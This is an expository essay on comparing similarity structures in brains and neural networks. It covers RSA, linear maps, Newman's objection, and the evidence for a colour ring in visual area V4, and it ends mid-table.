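# Flexible mappings and the ease of matching similarity structures in neural data

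## Comparing similarity structures, and when a match comes free

A similarity structure is the pattern of how alike the members of a set are. The members may be stimuli such as patches of colour, people's experiences of those stimuli, or the patterns of activity that the stimuli cause in a brain or an artificial neural network. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers compare these structures across systems. For example, they test whether a brain area's responses to colours have the same arrangement as the colour circle, and they often report a match. How informative a match is depends on the method, because some methods find one between almost any two systems that have enough neurons or features, including artificial networks that have learned nothing.

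These comparisons also matter to the philosophical debate over structuralism about sensory qualities, the view that an experience is the kind it is because of its relations to other experiences. For a structuralist, an experience of red is whatever experience has a certain place in the similarity relations among colour experiences. If a brain area reproduces those relations, it becomes a candidate for the physical basis of colour experience. That inference fails if the method would have found the same relations in any brain area.

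### Similarity judgements and quality spaces

Researchers usually start by collecting similarity judgements. They show people pairs of stimuli and ask how different they look, show three and ask for the odd one out, or have people arrange many stimuli on a surface with similar ones close together. Fleming and Shea (2024) explain in *Quality space computations for consciousness* that each procedure yields a table with one similarity value for every pair. Multidimensional scaling, a statistical technique, then places the stimuli in a space of few dimensions so that the distances between them approximate the table. In the resulting quality space, nearer points represent qualities that people experience or judge as more alike. For colour, the dimensions are hue, brightness and saturation.

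People judge the stimuli, but the quality space is supposed to describe their experiences. For richer material, such as faces or the meanings of thoughts, Fleming and Shea leave open whether the judgements rest only on how the experiences feel.

The claim about the brain is that subjective similarity follows from neural similarity, the distance between the activity patterns that realise two experiences. Fleming and Shea mention visual area V4, where activity follows the colour quality space, although an earlier area, V1, also carries enough information to tell the colours apart. They distinguish the use of similarities as a research method from structuralism. A scientist can use this method to search for the neural basis of colour experience even if the similarities are a contingent fact about colours and not part of what red is.

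Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, gives structuralism a formal test. A structure picks out each of its points only if it has no symmetries, meaning no reshuffling of the points leaves all the relations as they were. A perfectly regular colour circle fails, because turning it by one step keeps every distance the same. Real colour space is less regular and may pass. Chalmers (2012), in *Phenomenal Structuralism*, raises a related worry. Pure red and pure blue can both have the coordinates (1, 0, 1), depending on which axis comes first, so the coordinates alone do not determine which colour they describe. Kleiner also doubts that anyone has justified the assumption that the map from experience to brain preserves structure.

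### Two dissimilarity matrices for four colours

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems without matching their parts. For each system, the analyst builds a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a table of how much the system's responses to each pair of stimuli differ, and then correlates the two tables.

Suppose people rate the differences between four colours on a scale from 0 to 10, with these invented results:

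| Judged | Red | Orange | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Orange | 2 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Green | 8 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Blue | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

Suppose also that an experimenter records two neurons. Red drives them at (2, 0), orange at (2, 1), green at (0, 2) and blue at (0, 0), in spikes above baseline. One common measure of dissimilarity is the squared distance: take the difference in each neuron, square it and add. For red and green that is 2² + 2² = 8. The full table is:

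| Neural | Red | Orange | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Orange | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Green | 8 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Blue | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Each table is symmetric about its diagonal, so four colours give six distinct pairs. The judged values average 6 and the neural values 4.5. Multiplying each pair's two deviations from these averages and adding the products gives 23. The sums of squared deviations in the two tables are 34 and 25.5, so the correlation is 23 divided by √(34 × 25.5), or 0.78.

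With only four stimuli, even a score as high as 0.78 is weak evidence of a match. There are 24 ways to assign the four colour names to the four activity patterns, and two of them, including the correct one, score at least 0.78. The other swaps red with orange and green with blue, and it fits these neurons better than the correct labelling, with a score of 0.92. Analysts often reshuffle labels like this many thousands of times to find out what scores chance produces.

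The analyst in this example chose which neurons to record and which distance to use, but did not tune anything to raise the score. The next group of methods involves such tuning.

### Encoding models, probes and classes of map

A linear encoding model predicts each measured brain response as a weighted sum of a network's features. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) contains a compact version. Let X be a table with one row per image and one column per network feature, and Y a table with the same rows and one column per brain measurement. The analyst looks for the weights W that minimise

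$$\|Y - XW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2 .$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. This is ridge regression, and the penalty keeps the model from fitting noise when there are more features than images. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to held-out images, which were not used in the fitting.

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property, such as the hue of the colour a sentence mentions, from a network's internal activity. With both tools, a good score may come partly from the fitting rather than from the system under study.

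How large that part can be depends on the map class, the set of transformations that the analysis may use to bring one system into line with the other. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, define one class as stricter than another if it is a proper subset of it. Every one-to-one matching of units is also a linear map, for example, but most linear maps are not one-to-one matchings. Four classes nest in this way:

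| Map class | What the analyst may do | What survives any map in the class | Adjustable numbers, 100 units to 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | Pair each unit with a single unit | The response profile of each unit | None, only a choice of pairing |
| Rotation | Turn or mirror the whole space | All distances and angles | 4,950 |
| General linear | Stretch, shear and flatten as well | Straight lines and midpoints | 10,000 |
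| Non-linear | Bend the space | Only that identical patterns stay identical | No fixed limit |

The step from rotations to general linear maps matters most for claims about similarity. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that rotations preserve the distances between examples. A rotation therefore leaves an RDM of ordinary or squared distances unchanged, and two systems with identical RDMs of this kind differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a shift. General linear maps can change these distances. In the four-colour example, tripling the second neuron's response rescales only one axis, but it gives red a new nearest neighbour, because red and orange are now 9 apart while red and blue are still 4 apart.

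This step can make a large difference on real data. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) maps the final layers of four artificial networks onto people's brain responses and tests the maps on 515 held-out images. A map succeeds on an image if the brain pattern it predicts is closer to the pattern that image evoked than to any other image's pattern. Near-rotations succeeded on at most 29% of images and ridge regression on up to 51%, while guessing would succeed on about 0.2%. Maps from one brain to another through a shared space reached 82%. Because the images were new, memorisation cannot explain the gain from 29% to 51%. The networks did contain the relevant information, but their own distances matched the brain's less well than the ridge score suggests, because the regression first stretched and shrank the features to fit the brain.

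A non-linear map sometimes explains little more than a linear one. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), which compares how pairs of models represent the same prompts, a flexible kernel map explained only about 5 to 6 percentage points more variance than a linear map.

The strictest map is not always the best. Thobani and colleagues trained copies of one image-recognition network from different random starting points and tested which class of map could match the same layer across copies while still telling different layers apart. A version of one-to-one matching did badly because it did not show that corresponding layers were alike. A seven-layer non-linear network predicted corresponding layers very well but made different layers harder to tell apart. The best class was intermediate in flexibility. It undid the network's known activation function, applied a linear map and then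 reapplied the function.

### Newman's objection

The suspicion that two systems can trivially share a structure is much older than brain recordings. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the external world. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). He defined two systems as having the same structure if someone can pair off their members so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. One of his examples is a society of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, while the remaining two pairs are strangers. Four dots on a circle have the same structure if "knows" becomes "is next to", and so do red, yellow, green and blue on the hue circle.

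Newman's objection concerns claims of the form "there is some relation under which these things have structure W". Any collection with the right number of members satisfies such a claim. If a collection C has as many members as W has elements, then there is a structure on C that is isomorphic to W, which means that the two match element for element and relation for relation. To prove this, we pair the members of C with the elements of W in any one-to-one way, and count two members of C as related exactly when their partners in W are. In mathematics a relation is only a set of pairs, and those pairs exist as soon as the members do. For example, a key, a coin, a stamp and a button form a colour circle under the relation that holds between key and coin, coin and stamp, stamp and button, and button and key. From the claim that they have this structure under some relation, we learn only that there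 are exactly four of them.

Newman thought it would help Russell very little to exclude such made-up lists and count only real relations, because once the objects have names, it is easy to find relations that are not bare lists. He describes four events, one named with a Latin letter and three with Greek letters. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" links the first event to the other three. A defender of Russell would then have to separate important relations from trivial ones, and Newman saw no criterion for doing so when all we know about the relations is which objects they link. He concluded that a statement about structure is informative only when it concerns "a given, definite, relation".

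RSA meets this requirement because the analyst names the relation, distance between activity patterns, before seeing whether it matches the colour circle. An analyst who searches a large class of maps for one that turns the responses into a circle comes closer to claiming only that some relation exists. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* draws a similar distinction between two readings of Russell. If we know only that suitable relations exist, our structural knowledge amounts to a count of objects. Knowing which particular structure the objects have, up to isomorphism, is far from trivial, even though it leaves their identity open.

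Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, applies the objection to experience. Researchers typically accept that experience has a structure E if the elements of E are qualities of experience and the relation that E specifies exists. For a colour space, the points must be colour qualities, and every two of them must have a degree of similarity. But by Newman's theorem the relation always exists, so the second condition adds nothing and the claim constrains only the number of qualities. Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, show that similar conditions allow the same set of qualities to have two incompatible structures at once. Chalmers notes the same problem for phenomenal dimensions, the axes along which experiences vary. If any assignment of numbers to experiences counts as a dimension, then almost any set of experiences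 fits into colour space, so he suggests admitting only axes that correspond to natural or fundamental aspects of experience.

Kleiner's own reply is that the relation itself must refer to something in experience. For similarity, this could be the experienced likeness of two shades of red. To belong to a relation, an experienced feature must persist through every change of experience that preserves the relation and disappear in every change that breaks it. Set theory alone cannot guarantee that such a feature exists. Kleiner concedes that this test depends on a structure's symmetries, so once a structure has none, adding further relations doesn't change the result. Structuralism, as his 2024 paper defines it, requires structures without symmetries, so the test is weakest for the structures that a structuralist needs.

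### The same problem with finite data

Neural data have definite relations, so Newman's theorem does not apply to them directly. But a closely related result applies when the analysis allows general linear maps and there are few stimuli.

Suppose a system responds to n stimuli and its n response patterns are linearly independent, meaning that no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least n neurons or features. Put the patterns in the rows of a table X, and put any target arrangement of the same stimuli in the rows of a table Y. Then some matrix A satisfies XA = Y exactly. Kornblith and colleagues prove this by adding rows to both tables until they are square and invertible. There is also a direct recipe:

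$$A = X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}Y .$$

Multiplying by X on the left cancels everything except Y. Nothing in the argument depends on what Y is.

In an extreme case, eight neurons each respond to only one of eight hues. Every hue is then equally far from every other, so the responses contain no colour circle. But X is the identity matrix, so setting A equal to Y puts the hues on a perfect circle. Other choices of A arrange them in a circle in scrambled order, or in the shape of a letter of the alphabet. The arrangement comes entirely from the weights. Random response patterns would work just as well, because they are almost always linearly independent when there are enough neurons.

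The condition is easy to meet, since experiments often use tens or hundreds of stimuli while layers of artificial networks can have many thousands of features. Kornblith and colleagues point out that any similarity score that ignores invertible linear transformations therefore gives the same value to all such wide systems, however they arrange the stimuli. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) makes the same criticism, noting that all full-rank representations come out as equivalent when there are more dimensions than stimuli.

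RSA also loses its protection if the analyst can reweight features. With squared distances, the system's dissimilarity matrix is the sum of one matrix per feature. Eight stimuli form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. If there are 28 features whose matrices are linearly independent, and the weights can take any value, finding the weights means solving 28 equations in 28 unknowns, which has a solution for every target matrix. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of stimuli, so a guaranteed fit is harder to get with more stimuli. A hundred stimuli, for example, form 4,950 pairs.

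Many analysts allow only non-negative weights, which limits the similarity structures they can match. For example, red, orange and yellow might have one neuron each, with a target that puts orange halfway between the others on a straight line. The squared distances are then 1 for red and orange, 1 for orange and yellow, and 4 for red and yellow. Each neuron adds its weight to the squared distances of the two pairs that include its color. Solving the three equations gives weights of 2 for red, 2 for yellow and −1 for orange. Non-negative weights cannot match this target, because with them a feature that separates two stimuli can only increase the distance between them. A general linear map, which mixes features instead of only rescaling them, can still produce the straight line.

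### A map exists, it generalises, the system uses the structure

The claim that two systems "share a similarity structure" may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: a map between the systems exists, a map learned from some stimuli also works on held-out ones, or the systems themselves use the structure.

Linear algebra can guarantee that a map exists, as the eight neurons show. It cannot guarantee success on held-out stimuli. With ridge regression, the prediction for a new stimulus with response pattern x is

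$$\hat{y} = xX^{\top}(XX^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1}Y .$$

The new stimulus affects the prediction only through xXᵀ, which lists how strongly its pattern overlaps with each training pattern in the source system. The prediction is therefore a weighted sum of the training targets, with weights that depend partly on the source system's similarities. If those similarities are uninformative about the target, the prediction is too.

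If we fit the map from the eight single-hue neurons on seven hues, all seven land in their correct places on the circle. The response to the eighth hue overlaps with none of the others, so the map places it at zero, the centre of the circle, which corresponds to no hue. With just two neurons that follow the cosine and sine of the hue angle, two training hues that are not opposite each other are enough to determine the linear map, and the other six hues also land in their correct places. If the target were a scrambled circle, the eight-neuron system would still fit its training hues perfectly, but the two-neuron system could not fit all eight hues even if it were trained on all of them.

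Testing on held-out data is a much better check, but stimuli can share properties that have little to do with the claim being tested. A network and a visual area may both respond to brightness or contrast, and a map that exploits this will generalise to new photographs without capturing anything about objects or hue. Researchers therefore need a null model, a comparison case that lacks the relation of interest, to measure the score that arises without it. One example is an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights.

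Generalisation also doesn't establish that the system uses the structure. Kornblith and colleagues describe a transformation that shows why. If you multiply a layer's activity by an invertible matrix A, and its outgoing weights by the inverse of A, the network's output stays exactly the same, but the distances between activity patterns may be quite different. The same behaviour is thus compatible with many internal similarity structures.

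*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) finds, in its theoretical model, that networks trained on the same task from small random weights develop identical similarity structures, because they all reach the solution with the smallest weights. Other networks can perform the same task with very different similarity structures. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) reports that trained image classifiers performed similarly but had highly dissimilar representations, although certain categories, such as trucks and cars, were neighbours after every retraining.

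Evidence that the brain uses a similarity structure has to come from intervention. An experimenter changes the arrangement of activity patterns, leaves the later stages of processing alone, and checks whether judgements or behaviour change accordingly. Fleming and Shea propose brain stimulation and behavioural training as ways to do this in people.

### Noise and the best possible score

Even a perfect model will not correlate perfectly with noisy measurements. The noise ceiling is the best score any model can be expected to reach given that noise, and a simple version takes a few lines of arithmetic to calculate.

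Show each stimulus many times, split the repetitions into two halves and correlate the average responses from one half with those from the other. Suppose this split-half reliability is 0.5. If S is the variance due to the stimuli and N is the noise variance in one half, then S / (S + N) = 0.5, so signal and noise are equally large. Averaging the two halves leaves the signal alone and cuts the noise variance to N / 2. The reliability of the full data is therefore

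$$\frac{S}{S + N/2} = \frac{2 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67 .$$

A perfect model would predict all of the signal and none of the noise, so its correlation with the full data would be the square root of the reliability, √0.67, or about 0.82.

A model that correlates at 0.6 with these data has reached 0.6 / 0.82, or 73%, of the attainable correlation. It explains 0.36 of the variance out of a possible 0.67, or 54%. Papers report both figures, and the same result looks better as a share of the correlation. The calculation assumes that the noise in the two halves is independent. If both halves share a disturbance, such as a slow scanner drift that affects some stimuli more than others, the split-half figure includes it as signal and the ceiling is too high. Some researchers instead compute the ceiling from how well one person's brain data predict another's.

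## Colour space in visual area V4

The claim that visual area V4 follows the colour quality space comes from an experiment with eight hues and five observers. Brouwer and Heeger (2009), in *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, recorded activity in nine visual areas and found that the patterns in V4 formed a ring in the order of the colour circle. The patterns in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, did not form such a ring, although V1 activity predicted most accurately which colour a person was seeing.

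### Eight hues in the scanner

Brouwer and Heeger used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. They measured these changes in voxels, blocks of tissue that were 3 mm on a side. Observers saw slowly drifting concentric rings in one of eight hues for 1.5 seconds at a time. The hues were equally light and evenly spaced around a circle in CIE L*a*b*, a standard colour space in which equal distances are meant to match about equal differences in appearance. The observers watched a stream of letters at the centre of the screen and pressed a button when a black K followed a white K. This task kept their gaze and attention steady and did not involve judging the colours.

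For each area, Brouwer and Heeger pooled the voxels from all observers and sessions, about 4,500 in V1. They trained a classifier on all but one of the scanning runs and used it to identify the colours in the remaining run, where chance accuracy was 12.5%. In a second analysis, they modelled each voxel's response as a weighted sum of six hypothetical channels, each tuned to one hue. With this model, they could leave out all responses to one colour, estimate the weights from the other seven colours, and try to identify the omitted one.

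| Area | Classifier accuracy | Channel model, when a colour was missing from training | Ring in the main variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 93% | Fell from 81% to 45% | No |
| V2 | 73% | Fell from 64% to 43% | No |
| V3 | 73% | Fell from 61% to 34% | No |
| V4 | 73% | No significant fall | Yes |
| VO1, just in front of V4 | 48% | No significant fall | Yes, with one hue out of place |
| MT+, a motion area | 32% | Low throughout | No |

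The last column comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the responses vary most. The analysis does not use the colour labels, so it is not fitted to the colour circle. It only rotates the space and keeps the first two components, which gives the analyst far less freedom than a fitted linear map.

Brouwer and Heeger scored the pictures by taking each colour's two nearest neighbours in the plane and calculating the proportion that were also its neighbours on the colour circle. They called this proportion progression. With shuffled labels it averages 2/7, or 0.29, because each colour has two true neighbours among the seven others. Progression was significantly above chance in V4 and VO1. Cleaner data cannot explain the ring in V4, because V1 scored highest on clustering, a separate measure of how close together repeated responses to the same colour lie.

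MT+ also had a fairly high progression score, but Brouwer and Heeger dismissed it as an artefact because the average responses to all eight colours nearly coincided. The score depends only on which colours are nearest to each other, not on how far apart they are. The supplementary figures show each observer separately. Progression in V1 was low in all five observers, while the loop in V4 was mostly free of crossings in four and failed in the fifth.

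The missing-colour test is the stronger evidence because it uses colours left out of training. The V4 activity pattern for orange lay roughly between those for its neighbouring colours, so the model could place orange without being trained on it. V1 did worse, but 45% is still well above chance, so the two areas differ in degree.

### From a ring to a correlate of consciousness

A neural correlate of consciousness is a neural state that is minimally sufficient for a given experience. Many other brain events accompany an experience because they precede it, follow from it or share a cause with it. Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, propose using structure to rule these out. They assume that a scientist can identify an experience only by its place among other experiences, and that the brain mirrors this arrangement. On these assumptions,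 a researcher cannot look for the correlate of a single shade of red by itself, but must first find a neural system whose states correspond to the whole colour space.

Their structural similarity constraint requires the neural substrate of a family of experiences to share that family's structure. More exactly, there must be a map from neural states to experiences that preserves the relations and reaches every experience. Several neural states may map to the same experience, because people keep seeing the same colours after some of their neurons have died.

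Fink and colleagues conclude that, by this standard, V1 is probably only a statistical correlate of colour experience and V4 is the best current candidate for the real correlate. Fleming and Shea draw the same conclusion without relying on structuralism. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* (2026), a review, extends this kind of inference across the senses.

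Fleming and Shea also distinguish two hypotheses. The first is that people experience only relations between experiences they actually have, such as a red patch beside an orange one. The second is that the whole colour space contributes to every experience, so removing a part far from red would change what red is like even if the activity pattern for red stayed the same. Brouwer and Heeger showed one colour at a time and left the space intact, so the V4 ring in their data is compatible with both hypotheses.

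Fink and colleagues admit that every brain area would match a crude enough structure. This would happen, as in Newman's theorem, if researchers knew only how many experiences a person can tell apart. They think colour avoids this problem because colour space is complex and asymmetric. But this experiment held lightness and saturation constant and spaced the hues evenly, which removed most of the asymmetry and left a regular octagon. The ring in V4 would fit the octagon just as well if every colour label moved one place along. Kleiner's test for structuralism forbids this kind of symmetry.

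Even a perfect match might not settle which experience a person has. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* that two experiences must have the same relations to other experiences to be the same, but that having the same relations is not direct evidence that they are.

### How surprising is a ring of eight?

Eight labels can go on eight points in 8! = 40,320 ways. Turning or mirroring the circle leaves the order unchanged, and there are 16 such moves, so the number of different circular orders is

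$$\frac{8!}{16} = 2{,}520 .$$

If the colours lay around the loop at random, they would be in the correct order about 0.04% of the time. V4 looks impressive under this null model, even after we allow for the choice of areas, because the chance that at least one of nine areas has the right order is at most 9 in 2,520, or about 1 in 280. But a search of 10,000 places in the brain would find about four correct rings by chance, so researchers correct for the number of places they try.

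A different null model leads to the opposite conclusion. Brouwer and Heeger illustrated their method by simulating voxels that mixed the six hue channels with random weights. The first two principal components recovered the colour circle, even though the simulation included no learning about colour similarity and no representation of anyone's experience.

We can work out why. Suppose that many units have the tuning curve used in the simulation,

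$$f(\theta) = \max(0, \cos\theta)^2 ,$$

where θ is the angle between the stimulus and the unit's preferred hue, and that the preferred hues are spread evenly. The overlap between the patterns for two hues then depends only on the angle between them. The principal components of such a population are waves around the hue circle. Waves with one cycle carry 72% of the variance, waves with two cycles carry 25%, and almost all the rest belongs to waves with three. The one-cycle waves are the cosine and the sine of the hue angle, which are the coordinates of a circle. So without noise, the ring is certain. A machine for sorting coloured tiles would have one too, if its detectors were broad, overlapping and evenly spaced in hue.

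The two models disagree because shuffling the labels destroys both the smooth tuning and the circular arrangement of hues. A better match than the shuffled labels give may therefore show only that similar hues evoke similar patterns. A fairer comparison would keep the smooth tuning and remove whatever is supposed to be special about colour experience, but it is hard to say what that is for eight evenly spaced hues.

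Even so, an area can carry colour information without producing the ring, as V1 does. Brouwer and Heeger ran a second simulation with channels that compare the signals of the retina's three cone types. These channels are also broadly tuned, but they cover the perceived hue circle unevenly, and two greens that look alike can excite quite different cone channels. Random mixtures of these channels produced no ring and resembled V1 in several ways. The V4 result is therefore evidence that V4's tuning covers perceived hue more evenly than cone signals would, but it falls well short of identifying the basis of colour experience.

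The contrast with V1 also depends on considering only the components that carry the most variance. When Brouwer and Heeger tried all pairs of components, some pairs in V1 had high progression too. The best of these carried less than 2% of the variance, compared with about 11% for the first pair, and separated the colours poorly. Some pairs may have scored highly by chance, since even 30 components make 435 pairs. But neurons that receive signals from V1 need not weight components by their variance, so a component with little variance could still matter to the brain.

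A comparative constraint also has the built-in advantage that some area always ranks first. Even if all nine areas had identical hue tuning and differed only in noise, one would still have the best ring, and the constraint would favour it.

### Structure that the brain can use

Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, object to the constraint on other grounds. Researchers know quality spaces only through behaviour, mostly people's reports of how similar things look. If a neural structure mirrors experience, and if reports reveal the structure of experience, then the neural structure must shape the reports in a way that preserves its relations. Otherwise the neural structure and the reports would agree only by coincidence.

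The idea comes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who calls a neural structure exploitable if the relations between its parts can systematically affect later processing. Paßler and Doerig turn it into four criteria.

Sensitivity requires that a change in the structure has some effect on later processing. The physical layout of neurons fails this requirement, because moving a neuron while keeping all its connections would not affect the rest of the brain. A map on the surface of the cortex therefore cannot be the structure that mirrors experience.

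Organization requires small changes in the structure to have small effects and large changes to have large effects. A lantern whose brightness signalled the size of an army would meet this requirement, but Paul Revere's lanterns, one for an attack by land and two for an attack by sea, did not. Paßler and Doerig use this criterion against integrated information theory, which identifies an experience with a causal structure. Disabling a silent neuron changes a network's causal structure but not its current output, and therefore not any report.

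Exploitation also requires later stages to use the relations. Suppose V4 has a perfect ring, but the next stage keeps only the most active signal and silences the rest. Vision scientists have proposed such a winner-take-all readout for colour. After this readout, the signal for orange differs from the signal for red exactly as much as from the signal for blue, as with the eight single-hue neurons described earlier. An experimenter would still find the ring in V4, but the ring could not explain why people call orange similar to red.

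Contextualization concerns what the dimensions mean. Colour can be described by two opposed pairs, red against green and blue against yellow, and emotion can be described similarly, by pleasant against unpleasant and calm against aroused. Two brain areas could therefore have identical two-dimensional activity spaces, one for colour and one for emotion. The experimenter knows which stimuli caused the activity, but that information is not in the area itself, so only the areas' connections to the rest of the brain would make one of them a colour space.

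Better statistics could do only part of this work. A good null model, or a test with held-out hues, can show that similar stimuli evoke similar patterns, which covers the input side of organization. Sensitivity, exploitation and the output side of organization concern effects, for which trial-by-trial data could offer some evidence. If a person calls an orange patch redder whenever the V4 pattern shifts towards red, V4 may be shaping the report, although a common cause could produce the same link. The 2009 data cannot support this analysis because the observers reported only on letters. No analysis confined to one area can establish contextualization, because the colour space and the emotion space are identical by construction.

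Interventions would be more direct. Fleming and Shea describe one in which training intended to strengthen the connections between two points in the visual field also changed how far apart people perceived untrained locations to be. The equivalent for V4 would be to alter its hue geometry.

A structuralist can accept all this and still value the degree of match. Fink and colleagues never claimed that their constraint could pick out a substrate on its own, and Paßler and Doerig keep the degree of match as a "soft criterion". Brouwer and Heeger's results allow a rough estimate of how strong this evidence is. They decoded colours reliably from five areas, two of which had a ring. Suppose that the true basis of colour experience must have a ring, and that any other area with colour information has a two in five chance of having one. Finding a ring then multiplies the odds in an area's favour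 by 2.5. Five areas are too few for a precise figure, but a ring clearly provides some evidence, though much less than odds of 2,520 to 1 would suggest.

Failing the constraint is stronger evidence than meeting it. If the basis of colour experience must have the ring, an area without one can't be that basis. But this inference requires measurements fine enough to detect the ring if it is there, and a 3 mm voxel averages over a very large number of neurons.

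### Later measurements of neural colour geometry

The result in V4 has held up reasonably well. Brouwer and Heeger repeated the comparison in 2013 with hues from a space based on cone signals, and Fink and colleagues report that V4 again matched better than V1, V2 and V3. Ambati, Narhi-Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance*, improved on the original design by using each person's own pure red, yellow, green and blue, plus four mixtures. Ten people in the scanner rated how much redness, yellowness, greenness or blueness each stimulus contained. A whole-brain search with RSA found patterns arranged by hue similarity in and around V4, whichever rating people were making. In parts of the frontal and parietal cortex, the patterns depended on both the hue and the rating. It is natural to look in these frontal and parietal areas for the use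 of colour information in reports, though the correlations do not show that these areas receive it from V4.

The case against V1 has weakened. Hues change faster with cone signals around yellow than elsewhere on the hue circle, which makes it possible to distinguish perceived hue from cone signals. Macyczko, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Neural origins of hue asymmetries*, compared fMRI responses to pairs of hues with predictions from cone signals and from how different the hues looked. Perceived difference predicted the responses better in early visual areas, which suggests that the asymmetry arises as early as V1. In *Asymmetries in hue percepts and early cortical color coding* (2026), Macyczko, Kavcar and colleagues recorded electrical activity over the back of the head and found stronger responses to a fixed change in hue angle around yellow, matching people's judgements. Such an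 asymmetry is a better test than a regular ring because evenly spaced smooth tuning would not produce it.

Even the finding that V1 is better for decoding may depend on the method. *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* (2022), an optical imaging study, used equal numbers of pixels from each area and decoded eight hues more accurately from V4 than from V1 in every monkey. *The representation of object concepts across the brain* (2025) compared monkeys' responses to colourless shapes they had learned to associate with colours and to equally familiar shapes without such associations. V2, V3 and V4 responded more to the colour-associated shapes and V1 did not, which fits the exclusion of V1. But the effect was about three times as large in V2 as in V4.

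Processing choices can also introduce part of the geometry. Lin, Takano and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical Representation of Colors During Hue-Scaling and Color-Categorizing Tasks*, showed people 12 hues and fitted smooth bell-shaped curves to each voxel's responses before applying RSA. This reduces noise, but it also makes the responses to neighbouring hues more alike, which favours a ring-shaped geometry. Smoothing alone would not explain their main result, which was that colours clustered into categories more strongly in early visual areas when people judged the mixture of primary colours than when they named the category. An area's geometry can therefore change with the task, so a researcher who wants to match it to experience has to specify the task.

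Fink and colleagues predict that people with different colour spaces have different colour experiences, so individual differences offer another test. *Inferring Individualized Color-Vision Distortions from fMRI Hue-Representation Geometry* (2026) applies the missing-hue test to areas V1 to V4 in people with colour vision deficiency and recovers distortions specific to each person. A model that places the distortion in the retina and one that adds a cortical component detect the deficiency equally well but yield different corrections.

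Among people with normal colour vision, brain responses to colours are similar enough to decode the colours one person sees using data from others. *The colors we perceive follow consistent brain codes in all humans* (Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, 2025) describes a study in which Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels aligned people's visual areas using only black-and-white patterns, then used one group's responses to colours to identify the colours a second group saw. Because the alignment used no colour data, it could not have been tuned to make the colours agree. Bannert adds that we cannot tell from the result whether two people's experiences of a colour are the same.

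## Systems with different features and matching dissimilarities

The practice of comparing minds by the distances between their internal representations grew out of a philosophical dispute. Paul Churchland, a philosopher inspired by early neural networks, proposed that a brain represents a thing by a pattern of activity over its neurons. Each pattern is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, so two people represent dogs alike if their points for dogs have the same position. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore replied that positions can be compared this way only if the two spaces are identical. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) explain in a supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that the spaces are never identical in practice, because no two brains have the same neurons and connections.

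Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell found a way to compare networks with different input codes and different numbers of units. They trained the networks on the same data, then compared the distances between activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves. The networks divided their activity spaces in similar ways. Churchland considered this a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore, and RSA later developed from the same method.

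Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, objected that Churchland had answered a question about neural spaces when the question was about semantic spaces. The axes of a neural space are neurons, while the axes of a semantic space are properties that a thinker attributes to things, such as the width of a nose. Matching distances might show that two brains of different sizes are in similar states, but showing that those states mean similar things requires a further argument. For example, one person might think of dogs as small in size and medium in speed, and another might think of them as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. Their concepts of dogs would have the same coordinates in the two spaces but nothing in common in meaning.

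A structuralist can reply that relations are all there is to compare. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this position holism and contrast it with the view that a representation gets its content from its links to the world. But another of Fodor and Lepore's examples is a problem for holists too. Two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one also has an axis for animacy and thinks rocks are livelier than turtles. Their concepts match only if the comparison leaves out animacy. An RSA experiment can go wrong in a similar way, because it measures only the relations among the stimuli the experimenter chose.

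### Shape, texture and eight objects

Brouwer and Heeger's stimuli differed only in hue. Photographs of objects differ in shape, texture, size and many other properties, which often vary together. Suppose one system has a single unit that responds to elongation, and another has a single unit that responds to roughness. On a scale from 0 to 6, a marble scores 0 on both properties, an egg 1 and a stick 6. A pine cone scores 4 for elongation and 5 for roughness. The left half of the table gives the resulting distances. The right half gives the distances for four objects made for the purpose, a smooth ball, a rough ball, a smooth rod and a rough rod, which score either 0 or 6 on each property.

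| Natural pair | Shape system | Texture system | Crossed pair | Shape system | Texture system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble, egg | 1 | 1 | Smooth ball, rough ball | 0 | 6 |
| Marble, pine cone | 4 | 5 | Smooth ball, smooth rod | 6 | 0 |
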